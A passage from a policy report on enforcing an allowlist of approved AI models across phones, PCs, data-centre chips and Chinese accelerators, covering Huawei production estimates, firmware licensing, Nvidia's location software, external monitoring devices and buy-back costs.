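Web browsers would be a harder problem, because they are legitimate apps and a web page can now download a model and run it on the phone's graphics hardware. Apple and Google could reduce the memory available to web pages, but this would impair some legitimate sites. Android also lets people install apps from outside Google's store, and some makers let owners unlock the phone and install another operating system. Attestation would reveal that a phone was unlocked only to servers that requested it.

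A weakness of using attestation for an allowlist, on any device, is that the user may not need anything from whoever checks the report. A bank can insist on a valid report because the customer wants its services, but someone running a downloaded model on an unlocked phone can stay offline. A regulator would need to make going without attestation inconvenient in other ways, for example by having banks, app stores and mobile networks refuse unattested phones. Many people would presumably object, including those who unlock old phones to keep them working.

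An allowlist would be much harder to enforce on PCs. Most let the owner turn off the start-up signature check or install Linux, and replacing Windows would also remove any model check built into it. The TPM would record the change accurately, but nobody would be requesting its report. Some online games already require a PC to start in its secure mode, so owners may accept such conditions for one activity. They seem unlikely to accept them for all uses of a computer, and software developers would have practical reasons to refuse.

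Macs use chips closely related to those in iPhones, with the same kind of Secure Enclave, but Apple lets Mac owners lower the security settings and run another operating system. This difference is largely a matter of policy, and Apple could presumably lock future Macs as tightly as iPhones. No single company could do the same for the rest of the PC market, where many manufacturers build machines from standard parts.

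Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about verifying AI in mobile devices. They think that rules for computation in data centres could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, but that verification for AI-enabled weapons would still be limited then. They chose weapons as the hardest case, and acknowledge that they have probably missed approaches that would be reasonable for civilian devices.

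Much of their pessimism comes from military secrecy. A state won't let a rival inspect its weapons, because almost any detail could help the rival defeat them. That objection hardly applies to phones, which anyone can buy. But phones share two of the technical problems they describe: there are only speculative ways to prove that the model inside a device is the approved one, and the owner can change the software after an inspection. Checking a device's model would also probably require physical access to it, which might be feasible for a few thousand weapons but not for 860 million phones.

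One speculative solution they discuss is to pair each device permanently with a single encrypted model, so the hardware could never run another. This would satisfy an allowlist, but it would also rule out updates, and phone makers replace their models often. A simpler precedent in their report is the consumer GPS receiver, which has to shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so nobody can use it to guide a missile. But a receiver can calculate its speed and altitude from satellite signals, whereas a phone has no comparable way to test whether a model is dangerous.

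## Chips designed and made in China

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had sold AI accelerators of their own design with roughly the computing power of 900,000 H100s, about 4.5% of the world total. The American government could order Nvidia, AMD or Google to add a model check to their firmware, but it can't order Huawei to do so. Huawei designs the Ascend line, China's most widely used accelerators, and writes their firmware. Unless China takes part, each year's output adds to the hardware that an allowlist would not reach.

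Foreign suppliers have had some influence over how many of these chips exist. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, TSMC made the vast majority of the dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and Samsung supplied memory. An embargo on such parts can limit the number of chips, but it can't restrict which models a finished chip runs.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

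Huawei doesn't publish production figures, and estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI compared several of these estimates for its database and added one for 2026 in a later report on Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a median and a high scenario for 2025 to 2027.

The table shows units, with H100e in brackets. Epoch AI calculated its own H100e figures. The others use assumed values of 0.34 H100e for a 910B, 0.77 for a 910C and 0.5 for the newer Ascend 950.

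| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 450,000 (180,000) | 800,000 (530,000) | 1.5 million (880,000) | – |
| McGuire, median | – | 400,000 (310,000) | 1 million (640,000) | 2 million (1 million) |
| McGuire, high | – | 800,000 (620,000) | 2 million (1.3 million) | 4 million (2 million) |
| SemiAnalysis | 500,000 (190,000) | 805,000 (550,000) | – | – |
| Bernstein, a broker | 450,000, 910B only (150,000) | 700,000 (390,000) | – | – |
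| 36kr, a Chinese news site | 400,000, 910B only (140,000) | – | – | – |
| Financial Times | 200,000, 910B only (70,000) | – | – | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 (mix unknown) | – | – |

McGuire says 800,000 chips in 2025 is double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both published estimates close to that number. He cites a different SemiAnalysis estimate, of up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The two SemiAnalysis estimates may assume similar numbers of dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs in the larger estimate would need about 1.46 million. The main difference would then be whether Huawei had enough memory to finish the chips.

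The Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, as You and colleagues suggest. That would exclude chips built with dies from TSMC. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, while Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the number at over two million. The Huawei chips that Epoch AI counts for 2024 and 2025 would need only about 1.9 million dies, so Huawei could have built all of them with dies from TSMC. Its output in those years is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

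### Yield and memory

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now has to make most of the dies. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of its dies work in the generation of technology it uses for Ascend, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large dies suffer most, because each is more likely to contain a defect:

share of working dies ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

To illustrate this, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 665 mm² dies, the size used in the 910C, would work, compared with 35% of the 400 mm² dies that Huawei chose for the Ascend 950. Actual yields could be higher, since makers can switch off faulty parts of a chip and sell the rest. But the lower yield of larger dies helps explain why Huawei's newest chip has less computing power than the 910C.

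The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it, each holding 16 GB, before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, and then subtracts what Huawei had used by the end of 2025:

memory left = (13 million × 80% × 16 GB) − 122 million GB ≈ 45 million GB

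A 910C needs 128 GB, and about a fifth of chips fail when the maker joins the parts together, so this is enough for 280,000 more. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks, it could make only 150,000. Epoch AI also thinks that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, which leaves enough for another 150,000 chips. Its full estimate for 2026 has four parts:

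- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use the remaining stockpile
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's expected shipments, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The smuggling figure is highly speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but it makes up only about 5% of the total.

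Timing may also explain part of the disagreement between forecasts. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites JP Morgan's estimate that a chip takes about six months to make at SMIC and two more to package and assemble. A forecast based on the wafers SMIC starts in a year will therefore include many chips that Huawei can't sell until the next year.

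### Plans for 2027 and beyond

The HBM stockpile is likely to run out in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 depends on how quickly Chinese companies can make HBM. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 come to about 120,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's annual output could reach about 1 million H100e by 2028. Growth at a constant rate between those figures would give roughly 350,000 H100e in 2027. Another 750,000 chips with slower memory would add 380,000, for a total of about 730,000 H100e, less than in 2026. McGuire's median scenario gives 1 million. A range of 0.7 million to 1 million seems reasonable, though large-scale smuggling of memory could push output higher.

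Nvidia's output is far larger, at an estimated 23 million H100e in 2026, so the Chinese share of the world's computing power could shrink even as the number of Chinese chips grows. But on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. That year's output would equal more than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

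H100e also understates how useful these chips are for some work. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, at 4,000 GB a second. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone would rise from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028. The 950PR reads its memory at only 1,600 GB a second, but Huawei designed it for processing prompts, so it could suit agents.

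But Chinese chips tend to fall further short of their specifications than Nvidia's do. According to McGuire, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that a 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 77% that the two chips' specifications suggest.

### Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlun and others

Huawei's competitors have sold almost as many chips as Huawei, but their chips are much weaker. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up sales to date, using Epoch AI's data for Huawei and other estimates for the rest. Some figures for the smaller makers stop in mid-2025.

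| Maker | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The total is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Adding half of Huawei's 2026 output would bring the total to about 1.3 million by mid-2026, so the round figure of 1 million for all Chinese makers at that point was probably somewhat low.

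Cambricon may grow fastest. JP Morgan expected it to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027. If those chips are as powerful as Cambricon's average chip so far, the 2027 output would be about 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Cambricon and other rivals of Huawei to take a growing share of Chinese HBM, which would leave less for Huawei. Their growth would therefore raise the national total by less than the forecasts for each company would add up to, but an authority would have more makers to deal with.

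### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, lets outsiders check where some of these chips went. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. In a November 2026 study, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

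The study relies heavily on satellite images. Analysts measured the cooling equipment on each building, estimated how much heat it could remove and used that to estimate the electrical power. Coloured streaks in the images showed that fans were turning, which suggested that a building was in use. The analysts then estimated the number of chips from the power, taking into account which chips Huawei had sold by then and how long installation takes. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. It also reports that the four buildings with heavy cooling, three of them running, could cool 286 megawatts of equipment. As checks on that estimate, it reports that the substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230.

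Official figures provide another rough check on Epoch AI's satellite estimate for Huawei. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería a los* (2026) reports that the wider Horinger zone, with 62 data-centre projects at various stages, has 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the officials counted 16-bit operations, the zone has about 148,000 H100e, and Huawei has over half of that by Epoch AI's estimate. If they counted 8-bit operations, the whole zone has only 74,000 H100e, less than the estimate for Huawei alone. So either the official figure is for 16-bit operations or the satellite estimate is too high.

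Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. It now holds about a tenth of the Ascend computing power that Huawei had produced by the end of 2025. The rest is spread across many other sites, so inspecting the largest campuses would not be enough to verify a Chinese allowlist.

### China's share of the world's AI computing power

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records and production data that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there. The United States had received 72%. Epoch also estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That estimate measured ownership rather than location and left out smuggled chips, which probably explains much of the difference.

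ChinaTalk's figures imply about 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of the 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025, which is close to the 10% estimate. Chinese makers supplied half of China's total, and the rest came from legal and smuggled imports. A reader's comment on the article cites a Chinese government speech that gave 1.59 million petaflops for the same date. If that also refers to 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100e.

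ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use another million H100 equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) through data centres abroad. Much of this is modern Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, so a rule enforced through Nvidia could reach it.

### Open-weight models on these chips

Several leading open-weight models already run on Chinese accelerators. A Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so Huawei could adapt its software, and that DeepSeek's own servers use Ascend chips. DeepSeek also published V4's weights in standard formats that work with Nvidia's software. V4 can therefore run on either company's chips, so blocking it on Nvidia's would not stop someone with access to Ascend chips.

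Zhipu, another Chinese developer, says its GLM-5 can run on chips from Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame. Huawei's software also supports many of Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as powering popular models and starting to be useful for training.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that most of the text DeepSeek's models produced still came from Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, mainly for inference, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed this. The chips would provide about 81,000 H100 equivalents, as much as Horinger has now, and would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI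 expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Claims about training on Chinese chips deserve more caution. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. But running an unapproved model requires only inference, not training.

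### Roots of trust and keys

There is little public information about attestation on Ascend chips. Huawei's product documents describe signed firmware and secure boot for at least some of its AI hardware, which would partly meet the root-of-trust test. Huawei presumably holds the signing keys. It does not appear to offer outsiders a remote attestation service like Nvidia's, and no Ascend chip is known to refuse unapproved weights.

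Huawei has some of the necessary expertise. Its researchers wrote *Ascend-CC*, the design that measures a model's weights, layers and operating programs, and built a working version for Ascend chips. The design would meet the weight-coverage test if Huawei put it into its products, but there is no public sign that it has.

Hygon's server processors, which descend from an AMD design, can run encrypted virtual machines and attest to them with certificates that lead back to a Hygon key. It is unclear whether this protection extends to Hygon's AI accelerators. Even less information seems to be available about chips from Cambricon, Kunlunxin and the smaller makers.

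A Chinese scheme would probably also use different cryptography, because China has its own national standards for signatures (SM2) and hashes (SM3) and promotes them for sensitive systems. The same weights file would then have different fingerprints on Chinese and American lists. Two authorities could easily publish both fingerprints for each file, but they would first have to agree on which files to approve.

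### If China joins

If China required a model check in every accelerator sold from the start of 2027, the government could enforce it through about a dozen chip designers, most of which probably depend on the same few factories. The government also has some administrative experience, because companies in China must already register generative AI services before offering them to the public. That register covers services, not weights files, but it could be a starting point for an allowlist.

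The rule would reach perhaps 0.8 million to 1.1 million H100e of new chips in 2027. About 1.9 million H100e of chips sold by the end of 2026 would still need an update.

Such a scheme could stop a Chinese company or criminal group from running an unapproved model, because neither could sign its own firmware. It would do much less to reassure other governments about the Chinese state, which could order Huawei to sign an exception. China would have the same worry about the United States and Nvidia. Separate national schemes would let each state approve workloads by itself, and Petrie and colleagues warned that a state with that power could undermine an international rule.

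The Chinese and American lists might also differ. China would presumably approve DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, while an American authority might reject some of them. A model could then be illegal to run on an Nvidia chip in Texas but available from an Ascend server in Inner Mongolia.

Foreign inspectors could reduce the problem by testing chips bought on the open market and visiting large data centres. They would first need an exemption from US export controls, which Blablová and Rahman note effectively blacklist Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world.

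### If China stays out

If China did not participate, the stock of Chinese-made chips not covered by the allowlist would reach roughly 2.7 million to 3 million H100e by the end of 2027. Most would probably remain in China, because Huawei has too few chips to meet domestic demand and American sanctions discourage foreign buyers. But customers abroad could use the chips without buying them if a Chinese cloud company was willing to rent them out or run an unapproved model for those customers over the internet.

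An allowlist on Nvidia chips could also make Chinese ones more attractive. Fear of foreign control is already one of China's motives for making its own chips, and a mandatory model check would give Chinese companies another reason to switch. They couldn't all switch quickly. The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20% as demand has grown.

There may be more spare capacity than that price suggests. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimates that computing centres in China use less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, according to ABC Color. Some of the idle chips are probably too old, too scattered or too hard to program for large models. But if even a small part of the idle capacity is usable, Chinese companies could move a good deal of work off Nvidia hardware without waiting for new chips.

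## Bringing installed hardware in by update, registration or recall

Nvidia could probably bring most of its installed data-centre chips under a licence with a firmware update, provided their owners installed it. Apple and Google could do something similar for most phones through operating-system updates. Gaming cards and PCs are much harder to reach, because their owners can keep the old software. Buying those devices back would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and people determined to run unapproved models would be especially unlikely to sell.

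### Licensing chips through firmware

The most detailed plan for existing chips comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. It adapts an earlier idea called Offline Licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with licences from a regulator. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The firmware would work as follows:

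1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks for a licence with its own identity number, the regulator's signature and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. At zero it stops until it has another licence.

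Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the clock speed of an H100, the licence would last almost a week. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can request licences by email and copy them across.

The design requires signed firmware, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and some memory that the owner can't rewrite. Nvidia claims in its documentation that the H100 has the first two. Petrie infers that it also has the third, since the chip has to store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere. But that memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit, each would have to run for about 18 days for 100 spare bits to last five years. With 30 bits, each licence would have to run for two months, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that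 long. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to request a new authorisation each time it starts, which needs no record of old licences.

Petrie estimated that a prototype would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that deployment could happen within a year. More than two years later, no chipmaker appears to have released one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends firmware licensing, along with chips that shut down outside authorised areas. It presents these features as a supplement to export controls, and as a way to reduce smuggling but not end it.

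Offline Licensing is simple partly because it switches the whole chip on or off. Petrie thinks it would be easier to build than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. An allowlist would lose that advantage, because weights reach a chip as ordinary blocks of data and the firmware would have to recognize them as a model before checking them. Tying each license renewal to evidence of past use, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would avoid this but leave the problem of hidden virtual machines.

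### Why owners might not install it

A licence requirement applies to a chip only once the new firmware is installed. The old firmware doesn't expire or need to contact Nvidia. The protection against installing older versions doesn't help, because the stored minimum version rises only when the owner installs the update. A company that takes its H100s offline before updating them can therefore use them until they break, rather than running out of licences as it would after the update.

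Owners therefore need a reason to install the update. Petrie's first choice is a law that requires them to. Without one, the United States could make the update a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives should work well on large cloud companies, which buy new chips every year and need Nvidia's support. They would do little to persuade someone who bought a few used servers and wants nothing more from Nvidia.

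Owners could prove compliance through attestation, which would ideally show that the chip can no longer accept the old firmware. A missing report would then be suspicious only if the regulator knew the chip existed.

Hopper and Blackwell chips are the easiest to bring under the allowlist. The A100 also has signed firmware, but it lacks remote attestation, so an inspector might have to confirm the update in person. Google and Amazon could update their own fleets quickly, but they would be checking their own compliance.

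Nvidia might be able to write licensing firmware for recent gaming cards too, but regulators couldn't confirm remotely that owners had installed it. Gamers seldom update a card's firmware, and few would volunteer for an update that could stop the card from working.

Nvidia objects to this kind of control. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company as wanting "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify an operating licence, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

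### Checks in drivers and operating systems

Nvidia could ship a check in CUDA sooner than one in firmware, because it releases new versions of CUDA regularly and most users install them without much thought. Deciding what to check is difficult, because CUDA receives instructions to copy data and do arithmetic, while a separate program opens the model file. That program would be a more natural place for the check, but many of the popular ones are open-source, so anyone could remove the check from them. A check in CUDA would also miss programs that run language models through the graphics interfaces games use, so those interfaces would need a check too.

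Old copies of CUDA would keep working on old cards. Gamers have a reason to update, since new games often need new drivers, but a computer that only runs language models can keep the same driver for years. In late 2025, Nvidia also stopped regular driver updates for its gaming cards from before 2018. A CUDA check would probably deter casual users, who want a program that works when they click on it, but have little effect on anyone willing to spend an afternoon getting around it.

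Phones are more promising. An iPhone can install only operating system versions that Apple's servers still sign, and Apple usually stops signing an old version soon after releasing a new one. This works much like rollback protection. An owner can stay on the old version, as the owner of an offline H100 can, but apps gradually stop supporting it. A model check in the operating system could therefore reach most iPhones within a few years without changing the hardware.

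Android is less uniform. Google can update some of its own services directly on most phones outside China, but each phone's maker usually has to deliver changes to the operating system itself. Chinese phones sold without Google's services would need separate rules.

Microsoft could add a similar check to Windows, but it would have less effect because owners who disliked it could stay on an older version. Hundreds of millions of PCs were still running Windows 10 when Microsoft ended free support for it in October 2025.

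### The precedent of the mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one kind of work on consumer cards. In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for gamers, it began selling cards that ran at about half speed when they detected mining of Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on graphics cards. Nvidia applied the limit only to new cards, not to those people already owned. Miners circumvented it, first partly and then fully. Nvidia dropped the limit in 2022, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

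Mining was in some ways easy to detect because it was a single, well-known calculation, quite unlike drawing a game. An approved and an unapproved language model, however, may do exactly the same calculations with different numbers. A fingerprint check would not rely on guesses from the pattern of work, as the limiter did, but it would still have to detect when someone was loading a model.

The limiter slowed many miners for about a year, which had some value because mining profits depend on speed. A similar delay would be less useful for an allowlist, because a workaround published in the allowlist's second year would let every card of the same design run unapproved models, including cards that had been restricted until then.

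### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia now offers software that checks the location and condition of chips it has already sold but does not restrict what they run. Nvidia announced the software, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service to help data centres monitor their GPUs, and it is now free and generally available. A small program on each server sends readings such as temperature, errors and power use to Nvidia's cloud service. On supported chips, it also requests an attestation report, daily or on demand.

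An Nvidia official explained the location feature before its release, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It estimates where a chip is from the time messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

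If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 km away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would have to travel about 2,600 km and would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. The verifier also needs to know that the reply came from the right chip and not from a nearby decoy, and attestation helps confirm this.

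According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but supports attestation only on the last two. Evidence about the roughly 5 million Hopper chips is therefore weaker. Nvidia had explored support for the A100's generation, according to TRT World, but the released version doesn't include it.

On 30 November 2026, about a year after announcing Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia said it would require certain "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties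 or enforcement procedures.

The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 1% of the roughly 11 million Hopper and Blackwell chips in the mid-2026 estimates. The new requirement should raise that share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which own most of the chips.

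Congress could extend the requirement by law. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In early December 2026, several lawmakers wanted to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill. According to Infobae, Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply with the act, although the chip industry's trade association had called the requirements potentially unworkable.

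Even if the act passed, it would be a poor basis for an allowlist. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would apparently leave out chips that stay in the United States, and probably those already abroad that never change hands. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes a clause under which the act doesn't require a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions. Nvidia describes the software's program on each server as read-only, so the program can report a problem but can't stop a model.

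The case is still encouraging for anyone who wants to add controls after sale, because Nvidia made an optional tool compulsory without waiting for a new law. Nvidia could do this because its customers needed more chips, and its power to require licensing firmware would come from the same need.

### Devices added around the chip

Regulators could also leave the chip unchanged and monitor it from outside. This matters most for A100s and Chinese accelerators, whose attestation is missing or hard for foreigners to trust.

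One approach is to put a network tap on every connection between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The tap copies the traffic, hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks some intervals at random, and the owner must give the traffic from those intervals to a sealed computer on the site, which repeats the work with the approved model and compares the results. The hashes prevent the owner from substituting other data, and the inspector never sees customers' conversations.

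The sample can be small. If the inspector checks a share s of all intervals and the owner ran an unapproved model in n of them, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If the computer checks one in every thousand one-minute intervals, an owner who ran an unapproved model for 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, would face a 63% chance of detection. After three and a half days, the chance would be over 99%. These figures assume that the computer can reliably distinguish a different model from small rounding errors, and that all traffic passes through the tap. The tap detects violations but doesn't prevent them, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter the owner.

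Petrie and Aarne discuss devices that sit closer to the chip. A guard processor in a spare expansion slot might be able to read the accelerator's memory directly, since Nvidia supports such access for other companies' devices, and could then in principle check the weights stored there. But Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks that access, and a skilled owner might be able to fake the readings as they pass through other components. Another option is to replace the network card or the server's management controller with one that also acts as a guard.

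The guard needs a sealed enclosure so that the owner can't secretly disconnect it. A seal that shows tampering is enough if inspectors visit and the owner fears getting caught. If the owner might defy the rule openly, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently when someone broke in.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, and 5% if regulation required it. On a $30,000 chip, 5% is $1,500, or about $16.5 billion for 11 million chips. That is expensive but far cheaper than replacing the chips. These devices make sense in large data centres, where one inspection can cover thousands of chips. They would be impractical in private homes, and they can't reveal a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about.

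### Registration and buy-back

A register of chips would help all of these methods by showing a regulator which chips had not been updated or inspected. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining a central register with location checks, and estimates that a software-only location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The register could start with chipmakers' sales records, and much of the work would involve only a few large cloud companies.

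Checking that registered chips are still where they should be takes more effort. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checking signal delays first, then using video or site visits when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, and signal delays reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

Nobody has comparable records for gaming cards. Shops may know who bought some of them, but many now have different owners. Owners could register voluntarily, but someone planning to run an unapproved model would have a strong reason not to.

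A government could instead buy the hardware and destroy it. The table gives rough costs, using the middle estimates for mid-2026 and assumed prices that allow for age. The purchases could push prices up.

| Devices | Number | Assumed price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1 million | $5,000–10,000 | $5–10 billion |
| Nvidia Hopper | 5 million | $15,000–30,000 | $75–150 billion |
| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB | 4.5 million | $1,000–3,000 | $4.5–13.5 billion |
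| Other gaming cards with at least 8 GB | 100 million | $200–500 | $20–50 billion |
| Computers with at least 64 GB of fast shared memory | 2 million | $2,000–4,000 | $4–8 billion |
| PCs with at least 16 GB | 450 million | $300–600 | $135–270 billion |
| GenAI-capable phones | 860 million | $200–400 | $170–340 billion |

The A100 looks like the best candidate for a recall. It is hard to verify remotely, and many A100s probably belong to companies that a government could require to sell them. Recalling Hopper chips would cost about 15 times as much, and most of them could take a firmware update instead.

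Buying back large gaming cards also looks affordable, but it would achieve less. If half the owners sold, the government would spend $2 billion to $7 billion and about 2.25 million cards would remain, enough for more than 2,000 server farms of 1,000 cards each. The sellers would mostly be people with no interest in unapproved models. Many would spend the money on a new card, so the programme would make little sense until new cards had a built-in allowlist check.

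A compulsory recall wouldn't rely on volunteers, but without a register the authorities wouldn't know whom to contact. Offering a new card with a built-in check as a trade-in might persuade more gamers to hand in their old cards, but it would cost more per card.

### Which methods suit which devices

The table assumes that an authority has the legal power to act and that the maker cooperates, except where it says otherwise.

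| Device class | Firmware licence | Driver or operating-system check | Devices added around the chip | Registration | Buy-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | Yes, if owners install it | Weak without protected firmware | Yes, at known sites | Yes, with location checks | Too expensive |
| Nvidia A100 | Possible, but inspectors may have to confirm it | Weak | Yes, at known sites | Yes, for large owners | Plausible |
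| Google TPU and Amazon Trainium | Yes, but the owners hold the keys | Yes, with the same weakness | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary |
| AMD Instinct | Unclear, especially for older chips | Weak | Yes, at known sites | Yes, for large owners | Expensive |
| Chinese accelerators | Only if Chinese makers sign it | Only with Chinese makers' help | Yes, if China admits inspectors | Only with China's help | Impractical |
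| Gaming and workstation cards | Perhaps on recent cards, without remote proof | Deters casual users | No | Poor for existing cards | Partial at best |
| PCs, including those with large shared memory | Impractical | Weak, because most owners can change the system | No | Impractical | Affordable only for the largest machines |
| Phones | Less practical than a system update | Yes for most, with gaps for browsers and unlocked phones | No | Unnecessary if the system check works | Too expensive |

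## How long replacement takes

If every new data-centre accelerator enforced an allowlist from the day the rule began, three years later the older chips would provide only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. But most of them would still work, so the amount of uncovered computing power would have fallen by only about a quarter. Consumer devices would take longer to replace, because sales are roughly flat and some owners keep their devices for a decade. PCs could take 15 years or more to reach 95% coverage.

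### Counting the devices that remain

Suppose a rule covers every device sold from a certain date, and no update reaches the older ones. At any later time,

uncovered hardware = sum, over each sales year before the rule, of (units sold × fraction still working)

Makers shipped about 30 million desktop graphics cards in 2023, 34 million in 2024 and 44 million in 2025. If, for example, 60% of the 2023 cards, 75% of the 2024 cards and 90% of the 2025 cards still worked when counted, those three years would add about 83 million cards to the total. For data-centre chips, the same calculation works better in H100 equivalents (H100e) than in units.

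The uncovered share is the amount of uncovered hardware divided by all the hardware in use. New sales reduce the share but not the amount, which falls only when old devices break or their owners scrap or update them. Someone who wants to run one unapproved model needs a certain number of chips, regardless of how many compliant chips other people have bought. The share matters more for someone who wants to compete with the largest AI companies.

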